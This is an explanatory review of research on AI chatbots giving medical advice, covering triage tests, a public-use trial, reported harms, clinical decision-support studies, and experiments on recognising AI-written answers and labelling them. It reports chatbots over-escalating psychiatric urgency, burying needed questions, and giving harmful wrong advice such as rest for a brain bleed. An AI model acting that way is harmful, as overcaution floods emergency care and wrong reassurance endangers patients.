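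In psychiatry, most of the chatbots' errors were on the side of caution. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested systems such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 invented cases in March 2026. In 23 of 415 answers to emergency cases (5.5%), the chatbots underestimated the urgency and recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of the 786 wrong answers across all cases, 763 recommended more urgent care than was needed. Such advice can also frighten people and fill emergency departments with patients who don't need to be there.

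Each case in this test was written to fit a particular answer, which was then counted as correct. Weilnhammer and colleagues also had 50 clinicians rate the cases, and any two who rated the same case agreed only 63.1% of the time. The chatbots missed 8.1% of the emergencies on which the clinicians largely agreed. The chatbots had rated their confidence as high in all 23 of the misses counted against the original answers.

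Each psychiatric case was a single message, typically more than 500 words long, that contained all the facts needed to judge it. Patients rarely write like that, so Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, revealed cases to 11 models in stages. When the right response was to ask for more information before recommending anything, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even after being told to be brief, safe and focused on action. GPT-5.5 classified the replies. The correct answers came from real medical exchanges that GPT-5.5 had rewritten and that a doctoral student and a medical trainee had helped check.

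In May 2026, Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" It told them to sit down and sip water, listed more than a dozen symptoms that would justify calling an ambulance, and went through some common causes. It waited until the end to ask the questions that would have narrowed things down. Hua and colleagues did not object to the medical content, but a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in the reply.

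### What happened when members of the public used the models

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this directly in a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults from August to October 2024. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain each scenario. Participants imagined themselves in the patient's position, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was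 a web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

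Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out something important. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to say. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of all the conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario.

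The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a participant in Britain part of a US phone number and then recommended Australia's emergency number.

Participants also left out some of the correct conditions that the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions at the end, of which 38.7% were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

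The experiment has limits. Participants earned £2.25 for imagining an illness, and people who are really ill may take more care or panic. The scenarios covered common conditions. The models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about the tests of newer models. The researchers repeated it with an AI model in place of each participant. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on a scenario did not predict how real people had done on it. Zhu and colleagues also used a simulated patient, so GPT-6 Astra's results may not hold for people who forget to mention a symptom or misread the reply. In *Insights from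 CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on this experiment and the ChatGPT Health test, the hospital physician Sumant Ranji argues that these systems should be tested on real-life triage and that clinicians currently do better.

The experiment is relevant to the first premise of the case for detection because it compares models with what people would otherwise have used, but it only partly supports that premise. The models usually had the right answer, and much of the failure came from getting information into and out of them.

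### When a doctor checks the answer first

Clinicians who review AI-drafted replies are supposed to catch errors before patients see them. The best available sign that they sometimes fail is the simulation mentioned earlier, in which 19 of 20 physicians sent at least one reply containing an error. That figure doesn't show what share of the errors they missed, because a physician who missed one error counts the same as one who missed them all.

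The number of errors that reach patients also depends on how often clinicians use the drafts. Clinicians in the New York health system described earlier ignored about four in five, so mistakes in those drafts did not reach patients. The risk may grow as drafts improve, because clinicians who rarely find anything to correct have less reason to read closely.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

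DeVerna and colleagues recount the best-known case of harm. A 60-year-old man who had read about the health effects of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. He replaced his salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning. They learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to explain what he had done.

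The medical cause is well established, since bromide is toxic and the man had been eating it. ChatGPT's part is less certain, because the evidence for it is his own account and his doctors could not retrieve the conversation. They wrote that they would never know for certain what the chatbot had told him. It may have recommended bromide as a salt substitute, or it may have named bromide as a chemical alternative to chloride without suggesting that anyone eat it, which would still be a serious failure in a conversation about diet. No one can tell whether he would have found the same idea through a web search. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can contribute to a serious injury, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

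DeVerna and colleagues also cite a July 2026 *New York Times* report on a lawsuit's unproven claim that ChatGPT led to a man's near-fatal health crisis. Lawsuits could become a useful source of evidence, because a court may be able to order a company to hand over chat logs like the one the bromide patient's doctors never saw.

Harm from fake doctors is just as hard to establish. The Auckland eye surgeon described earlier knew of no patient who had used the "miracle cure" in the fake video. If someone stopped their glaucoma treatment because of the video, their sight would fade gradually, much as it would if the treatment had failed.

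### Why an error rate is not an injury rate

According to Mount Sinai, OpenAI has reported that about 40 million people a day use ChatGPT Health for health information. If each had one conversation a day, and GPT-6 Astra's 0.2% rate held for real conversations, about 80,000 conversations a day would contain a misleading or potentially harmful statement.

That would not mean 80,000 injuries. A false statement hurts someone only if they believe it and act on it, the action is dangerous for them in particular, and no doctor, pharmacist or relative steps in first. Nobody has measured how often all of this happens. The 80,000 would also leave out some injuries, because an answer with no false statements can still do harm if it omits a crucial warning or puts it at the end of a long list.

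Test questions also differ from the questions people ask. The *BMJ Open* researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common, and Zhu and colleagues used many published case reports, whereas a typical user may want to know how long a cold lasts. DeVerna and colleagues cite research in which answers to health questions were substantially less accurate and less consistent in languages other than English. They add that people with limited health literacy or no regular access to care are among those most exposed to AI health guidance, and that harm to them is especially likely to go unnoticed because they are less often in follow-up care.

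People harmed by AI health advice may not realise it. A chatbot may wrongly reassure someone about a lump, and that person may get a cancer diagnosis a year later without connecting the two. The company that holds the conversation has no way of knowing about the diagnosis, and the hospital has no reason to ask about a chatbot.

All of these error rates come from chatbots, and none of the tests sampled videos of synthetic doctors. Those videos may well be less accurate, since their makers often have a product to sell. We can't infer their accuracy from chatbot error rates, because whoever writes the script decides what the synthetic doctor claims.

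### What doctors blame

Few US physicians see AI chatbots as the main driver of medical misinformation. Healthtech Analytics' *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) reports on a survey of US physicians by the Physicians Foundation, a non-profit group. In 2026, 31% said that misinformation influenced their patients a great deal, up from 24% a year earlier. Asked for its biggest driver, 48% chose social media and 3% chose AI chatbots. A third thought that AI frequently contributed to medical misinformation, compared with 85% for social media and 74% each for influencers and word of mouth. In addition, 28% said that government health agencies spread misinformation very often, which would be a problem for a chatbot that relies on official sources.

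The physicians were giving their impressions, and they can only blame a chatbot if they know that the patient used one. In the Polish survey described earlier, most people who had used AI before a visit said they had not told a physician. The categories in the physicians' survey also overlap. If a patient stops taking a medicine because of a Facebook video of an AI-generated doctor, the physician will probably count that as social media and may not know that AI made the video.

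## What good do AI medical answers do?

AI medical answers are probably most useful to people who would otherwise get little or no attention from a doctor. Raters have repeatedly preferred a model's answers to doctors' quick replies on a public forum, and in a Boston clinic an AI system's lists of possible diagnoses were about as good as the doctors'. Evidence that patients end up healthier is much weaker. In a randomised trial in Kenya, clinicians with an AI adviser appeared to make better decisions, but their patients did not clearly recover better.

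### The case for access

DeVerna and colleagues worry mainly about hidden harm, but they also make a good case for the technology. Reliable health information online is often written for clinicians, and doctors tend to use jargon that leaves patients confused or reluctant to ask more. A chatbot can put the same information in plain language and explain it again as often as the patient likes. Patients can use it at any hour, without having to feel embarrassed, and read the answers at their own pace. DeVerna and colleagues note that it may be the only medical advice some people can afford if they face a language barrier, read with difficulty or have no access to health care.

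The argument is even stronger where doctors are scarce. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report 12.8 general practitioners per 10,000 people in Western Europe, 2.77 in China and 0.9 in Eastern Africa in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*. Training enough doctors to close that gap would take decades, and patients need care in the meantime. Someone who favours wide use can therefore accept that models make serious mistakes and still think many patients are better off using the models.

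### Who uses AI for health advice, and why

DeVerna and colleagues' figure of one-third comes from a survey of 1,343 adults that KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, conducted in late February and early March. In the past year, 32% had used AI for advice on their physical or mental health, compared with 80% who had asked a health professional and 68% who had used a search engine. In June, KFF reported that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

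Most often, people looked up symptoms or general information about a condition (27% of all adults). Others wanted an explanation of a test result or diagnosis (19%) or a comparison of treatments (19%), and 16% wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor at all. KFF also asked users for their reasons:

| Reason for using AI for health advice | Users who called it a major reason |
|---|---|
| Wanted quick or immediate information or support | 65% |
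| Wanted to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider | 41% |
| Felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately | 36% |
| Received test results before being able to discuss them with a provider | 28% |
| Could not afford to see a provider | 19% |
| Had no regular provider or could not get an appointment | 18% |
| Thought the information as reliable as a provider's | 18% |

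GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* arguing that growing reliance on chatbots reflects failing access to care more than a taste for technology. The survey supports this for some groups. Among users under 30, 38% gave the lack of a provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost. Most users, though, mainly wanted a fast answer. People without health insurance were no more likely than insured people to use AI for physical health, but were about twice as likely to use it for mental health (30% compared with 14%).

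A chatbot spares people the embarrassment of telling another person about a health problem, but they are still sharing it with a company. In the survey, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, and 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded details such as test results or a doctor's notes. DeVerna and colleagues point out that the main chatbots are not covered by the rules that protect patients' records in ordinary medical settings.

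### Doctors' answers on Reddit

In the best-known comparison with doctors, from 2023, Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 patient questions that physicians had already answered on the online forum Reddit. Three health professionals assessed each pair of answers, making 585 evaluations in all. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the evaluations and rated its answers significantly higher for both quality and empathy, according to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*.

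Reddit answers were a low standard to beat, because a doctor who replies to a stranger there has no medical records, can't examine the patient, and doesn't have to write more than a line. The comparison also couldn't show whether either kind of answer would improve anyone's health.

Another objection is that the raters may have been judging style. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* gives this some support. It repeated the comparison with a large group of online participants, who also preferred the chatbot, and then coded the wording of the answers. The chatbot's answers more often validated the patient's feelings, praised the patient for seeking help and followed a clear structure. The doctors' answers were more directive and seemed more hurried. But the chatbot's answers also contained more biomedical information, so style is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

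Newer models have done well in the same kind of test. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors judged replies to health questions from Reddit in ten areas, including empathy, recognition of uncertainty and use of references. Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90% favourable ratings in nine areas, and GPT-5 did so in seven. Replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians received at least 45% unfavourable ratings in nine areas. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but the models were compared with forum posts that doctors wrote in their spare time.

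### Patients who consult an AI system before their doctor

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it between April and November 2025 with 100 adults who had urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit while a physician watched the screen. The doctor due to see the patient then received the transcript and a summary. The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat, though they spoke up three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

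Eight weeks after each visit, three internists worked out the patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had listed it, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments. It was among AMIE's first three suggestions for 73 patients and was the first for 55.

Brodeur and colleagues did more than the Reddit researchers to keep style from influencing the ratings. They cut AMIE's and the doctors' lists of diagnoses to the same length and had a model rewrite both sets of treatment plans in one template. The physicians who rated them guessed the source correctly 59% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. Their ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the raters judged the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

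The comparison was not entirely even, because the doctors could examine their patients, unlike AMIE. They could also read AMIE's suggestions before making up their own minds. Their access to those suggestions may have inflated AMIE's accuracy too, because for 52 of the 98 patients the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgement that no test had confirmed, and AMIE's list could have influenced it. All of the patients used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it improved their care.

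A larger trial in China did have a control group. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 people at two hospitals to see a specialist with or without first using a chatbot called PreA. Some of them were relatives attending on a patient's behalf. PreA asked about symptoms for about three and a half minutes and wrote a referral report, which the specialist read in about 15 seconds. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who had not. The patients who had used PreA on their own also rated ease of communication with the doctor higher, at 3.99 out of 5 against 3.44.

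Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings. The specialists rated PreA's reports more than twice as highly as the control group's for coordinating care, but the control reports gave only the patient's age and sex. The trial shows that the chatbot made short consultations shorter and more pleasant, but not whether it made them medically better, because none of the main measures was a health outcome.

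In both studies, a doctor saw the patient afterwards. The studies are therefore good evidence for using AI to prepare for a visit, but only indirect evidence for the access argument, which is largely about people who have no visit scheduled.

### AI systems that advise the clinician

Clinicians can use models for paperwork, such as letters asking US insurers to approve a treatment. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, found that the letters models wrote were clinically strong but often lacked billing codes. The greater hope is that models will catch clinicians' mistakes before they affect patients.

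Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI medical advice on a large scale. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. A tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision, and the patient never sees the tool.

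Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or roughly one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. The officers also seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% over the study. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the paper, and both organisations had an interest in a good result.

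*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. This trial was more independent of OpenAI. The Gates Foundation funded it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, although Penda employees were again among the authors. The researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and checked whether treatment had failed within 14 days for more than 9,000 of their patients.

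Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the likely effect was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit in these clinics, but it may have a small one.

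Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. There are several possible reasons the tool still made so little difference to patients. About 98% of the control group's treatments succeeded, which left little room for improvement, and Penda already audits its clinicians closely. Officers also ignored much of the advice. In a sample of 1,000 red warnings, the experts rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 19.5% in full. The tool may also have improved the officers' notes more than their care.

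Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026), a US radio network, reports that Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. If that had happened, the child might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and the trial would have recorded no failure. One clinician's recollection can't show how often the tool does this, but it illustrates a kind of benefit the trial could have missed.

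The model cost about four US cents per patient, not including the cost of building the software or persuading staff to use it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, although officers prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often as before.

### Better than what?

Whether AI advice counts as good depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* warns that trials often compare patient chatbots with a weak alternative, such as minimal educational material, which can bias the results. The right comparison is with the help a particular patient would otherwise have had.

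For some patients, the alternative to an AI answer is a doctor's considered answer. Korom and colleagues note that leading models now often outperform physicians on benchmarks, but two comparisons that used real patients or real questions were less favourable to the models. AMIE roughly matched the Boston doctors on diagnosis and did worse on practicality. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's answers with physicians' answers to questions about complex problems with medicines, asked by health professionals, mostly physicians. The physicians' answers were markedly better, and ChatGPT's were three to eight times as likely to contain factual errors. The paper suggests that finding and correcting those errors might sometimes take a physician longer than writing an answer from scratch. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both studies, so the gap may have closed. But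 anyone who can easily get a careful answer from a specialist has little to gain from replacing it with an AI answer.

Many more people get a hurried answer from a doctor, and the models compare much better with that. Tao and colleagues tried to improve PreA by training a copy of it on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics, where the average visit lasted between one and a half and four minutes. The training made the copy worse. In tests with simulated patients, experts scored its diagnoses 2.47 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for the original. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases where one was needed, and it picked up the doctors' unfriendly tone. The doctors may have been capable of better work, but they had only a few minutes for the average patient, and a chatbot isn't under that time pressure.

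On the evidence so far, the advantage disappears when the alternative is a web search. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public who used AI models chose no better course of action than those who mostly searched the web, a result Reuters summed up in the headline *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). Those models date from 2024. The comparison is also becoming less meaningful, because search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results, so someone who avoids chatbots and uses Google may still be reading a model's answer.

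The remaining alternative is no advice at all, the case where AI could help most but which is hardest to test. Li and colleagues gave a chatbot called P&P Care to 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, 59% of them in rural areas. They had wanted to compare it with ordinary care, but there were too few primary care doctors, and the available doctors did not want their consultations recorded. Instead, everyone got the chatbot, and the trial tested whether short training videos helped people use it. People who had watched the videos scored 2.95 for awareness of their own health needs, against 2.34 for the others. About 82% of all participants found the chatbot more useful than their current primary care, but this may reflect how poor that care was, and it doesn't show that anyone became healthier.

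Wrong medical advice can be worse than none. A person with chest pain and nobody to ask might go to hospital out of fear, but stay home if a chatbot wrongly reassures them. In KFF's survey, about four in ten people who had used AI for physical health advice did not see a doctor about the problem afterwards. Some of them had a cold and saved themselves a trip, but others may have needed care, and the survey didn't measure how many did.

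### Who might be left out

AI systems sometimes work less well for the people who could gain most from them. The Boston study excluded patients whose main language was not English and those who could only take part on a phone. DeVerna and colleagues' warning about weaker answers in other languages applies to patients who turn to a chatbot because they can't talk to their doctor. The two Chinese trials suggest that developers can build useful systems in other languages if they design them with local people. Even so, the training videos helped rural participants less than urban ones. In an early trial run of P&P Care in mountainous areas, only four of ten patients completed a consultation before engineers adapted the software to poor internet connections.

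Another, longer-term fear is that cheap AI advice will replace investment in human care. DeVerna and colleagues argue that giving imperfect systems to underserved communities may weaken the incentive to provide those communities with doctors and nurses, and so widen the gap the systems were meant to close. They offer this as a possibility and cite no case where it has happened. It is plausible, since a health ministry short of money can compare AI advice at four cents a patient with the cost of a doctor's or nurse's salary.

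The Chinese hospital trial gives an early hint of how hospitals use the time that AI saves. Specialists who took part saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues who did not, and patients in both groups waited about equally long. The comparison was not randomised, and doctors had some control over their own pace. If the comparison is right, the hospitals used the chatbot to treat more people but spent less time with each. That would be a real gain for patients who would otherwise have been turned away.

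## Can people tell who wrote a medical answer, and what changes when they are told?

Readers can barely tell an AI medical answer from a doctor's answer of similar length. In most tests they were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When people learn that AI wrote an answer, they tend to trust it slightly less, and in some experiments they are also less willing to follow it. The case for detection depends on this knowledge helping people tell good advice from bad, and there is little evidence that it does.

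### Guessing who wrote an answer

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. Four physicians judged whether the AI answers were accurate, replying "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers used these replies to sort the AI answers into a high-accuracy group (56%) and a low-accuracy group (44%). They then picked 30 answers from each group, along with 30 by doctors, for three experiments with about 100 people each.

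In the first experiment, people read ten answers each and said whether a doctor or an AI system had written them. They correctly identified 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, which is about what they would have scored by guessing. Yet their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Some of the doctors' answers contained typing errors, which models rarely make, but people still did no better than chance on the doctors' answers.

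In the second experiment, other participants rated the answers without knowing the source. Their average trustworthiness ratings, on a five-point scale, were 4.26 for the high-accuracy AI answers, 4.06 for the low-accuracy AI answers and 3.85 for the doctors' answers. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI answers as the doctors' answers. Shekar and colleagues conclude that people may act on harmful AI advice.

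That conclusion depends on how bad the low-accuracy answers were. Three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer in that group, so some may have been merely debatable. The physicians also seem to have known that a model wrote the answers. Six other physicians, who rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. The study is therefore better evidence that people can't recognise AI answers than that they trust dangerous ones.

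### Other recognition tests

Similar tests began within two months of ChatGPT's release. *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) showed US adults ten messages from real patients, each with a reply from either ChatGPT or a health professional. *ChatGPT- versus human-generated answers to frequently asked questions about diabetes* (Hulman, Dollerup and colleagues, 2023) gave the staff of a Danish diabetes centre two answers to each of ten common questions and asked which one ChatGPT had written.

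Three later tests used medical students' work. Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, asked doctors and humanities scholars to pick out ChatGPT's version from pairs of long German essays. Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues (2025), in *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, gave educators sets of four reflective pieces written by students, by AI or by both. *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance* compared students' and Microsoft Copilot's answers to essay questions. Random guessing would have scored 50% in each test.

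| Test | Readers | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nov and colleagues | 392 US adults | 65% |
| Hulman and colleagues | 183 diabetes centre staff | 59.5% |
| Doru and colleagues | 22 medical experts and 13 humanities scholars | 70% |
| Wraith and colleagues | 28 medical educators | 36–64% of the AI reflections |
| *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance* | Graders of medical school essays | 53% |

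Licensed mental health clinicians also scored at about chance when they guessed who had written psychological advice, according to *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*.

Some features of the tests probably raised the scores. The Danish staff and the German experts could compare two texts, and they knew that exactly one was ChatGPT's. Nov and colleagues told participants that five of the ten replies came from a chatbot and paid a bonus for correct guesses. Someone reading a patients' forum has no second text to compare, no warning that a chatbot may have written a reply, and no bonus for spotting one.

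Other features of the studies also lowered the scores. Nov and colleagues and Hulman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for answers about as long as the human ones, and cut lines in which it recommended seeing a health professional. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* did not match the lengths and removed only obvious giveaways, such as a statement that the writer was an AI. In that study, three physicians who saw ChatGPT's answers beside other physicians' answers picked out ChatGPT's at least 98.6% of the time. ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, and the physicians' 77. People can evidently recognise a chatbot's default style, at least side by side with a doctor's, but anyone can hide that style by asking the chatbot for a shorter answer.

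Readers seem to rely much more on style than on medical content. Doru and colleagues recorded 187 reasons for their experts' choices, and only three concerned errors of content. The experts typically suspected ChatGPT when a text was repetitive, padded or lacked a clear line of argument. The doctors were not significantly better than the humanities scholars at identifying who wrote a text.

This might suggest that people could learn the signs, but Doru and colleagues did not test whether instruction helps. The evidence on whether practice helps is mixed. At the Danish centre, staff who had used ChatGPT were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the others. In the German test, users were right 74% of the time and non-users 67%, a smaller gap that could easily be due to chance.

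People looking for AI writing can also mistake human writing for it. In a University of Pennsylvania study, *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, health professionals judged ten replies to patients by a GPT model and ten by doctors. They recognised 73% of the GPT replies but mistook half of the doctors' replies for AI, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. Patients who have learned to be suspicious could make the same mistake about a message their doctor wrote without AI.

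None of these tests used a model released in 2026, and most used GPT-3.5 or something older. In the 2025 Boston study of Google's AMIE described earlier, physicians did not clearly beat chance either, but the researchers had deliberately evened out differences in style. Newer models can imitate a doctor's manner more closely, but readers have also seen far more AI text than they had in 2023, so scores could now be higher or lower. The tests also did not cover synthetic doctors in videos, where viewers have different clues, such as faces and voices.

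### A small loss of trust

Researchers test the effect of being told the source by keeping the text the same and changing only the stated author. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two such experiments, with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four short online exchanges between a patient and an adviser, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group was told that the adviser was a physician, another that it was an AI chatbot, and a third that a physician and AI had worked together.

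People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved, but no harder to understand. The differences were small. In the first experiment, the reliability ratings of the "physician" and "AI" groups differed by 0.28 standard deviations, so they overlapped a great deal.

People rated advice labeled as coming from a physician and AI together no higher than advice labeled as coming from AI alone. This is awkward for hospitals because only the joint label was true, since ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had checked the edited versions.

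Patients of a US health system reacted similarly. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of Duke University Health System's patient panel in late 2023. The survey presented replies to imagined messages about a prescription refill, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Each reply was written by either physicians or ChatGPT and came with a note that named a human author, an AI author or no author.

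On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for ChatGPT's replies than for physicians', regardless of the note. It was 0.13 points lower when the note named AI than when it named a human. Satisfaction was high in every case, at 78% with an AI note, 82% with a human note and 81% with no note. On these figures, patients of a health system that sent AI replies and disclosed it would still be slightly more satisfied than patients of one whose doctors wrote every reply. However, the panel consists of volunteers, and those who answered were older and better educated than those who did not.

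Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, also varied the real source and the label separately, with 142 mostly young adults. Readers trusted GPT-4's answers slightly more than health professionals' answers (3.97 against 3.89 out of 5). They trusted answers labelled as AI less than answers labelled as human (3.82 against 4.04). Trust was highest for GPT-4's answers falsely labelled as human.

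Labels do not always matter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* reports a trial in which young people's ratings of anti-vaping advertisements did not depend significantly on the stated source. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* describes an experiment in which a label made viewers think a video less authentic but did not directly change their trust in it or their intention to share it. Neither result rules out a small effect. Together with the other results, they suggest that a plain "AI" label has little influence and that an answer's content can matter at least as much.

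### Would people still follow the advice?

People who trust AI's medical advice less may still be curious about the tool that gives it. In Reis and colleagues' second experiment, people who thought AI was involved were less willing to follow the advice, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Nearly equal shares did so after reading about a physician (19.3%) and about an AI chatbot (18.5%).

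In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) asked 1,502 US adults whether a fictional patient should take advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a four-point scale, agreement in the two scenarios about diet and chest pain averaged 3.36 for the nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. Calling the AI a specially trained nurse made no difference overall, but people sceptical of doctors tended to think the AI nurse more competent. The researchers excluded anyone who could not correctly name the source. Many ordinary readers would presumably overlook a label, so its average effect would be smaller.

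In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, labels had no clear effect on participants' willingness to follow the advice. The experiment had only 100 participants divided among three labels, too few to detect a small effect.

Outside health, labels have had even less effect on intentions. In two experiments, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-generated images from social media. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the posts but had little effect on whether people said they would share them. In the first experiment, labels that called the content artificial, manipulated or false did reduce the intention to share. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 92% of participants believed the label on a message about public policy, yet labeling it as AI-generated did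 not make it significantly less persuasive.

These findings all come from surveys of people who were not seeking care at the time. None of the experiments followed patients to see whether a label changed what they took, stopped taking or asked their doctor about. Someone in pain might ignore a label that a survey participant reads carefully.

### Telling good advice from bad

A label helps people tell good advice from bad if it makes them doubt wrong answers more than right ones. Most of the experiments above could not test this, because Reis and colleagues, Cavalier and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues used only answers they had checked beforehand, and Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts.

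Shekar and colleagues' third experiment did include both high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers. Participants trusted the high-accuracy answers more when they were labelled "Doctor" than when they were labelled "AI" or "Doctor assisted by A.I.". The labels made no significant difference to trust in the low-accuracy answers. An honest "AI" label would therefore have lowered trust in the good answers somewhat and left trust in the poor ones about the same. This evidence is tentative because the groups were small and Shekar and colleagues defined low accuracy generously.

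There is better evidence from news. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which people rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, because they assumed that AI had made up the whole story. This happened whether the claims were true or false, so the label didn't help readers identify the false headlines.

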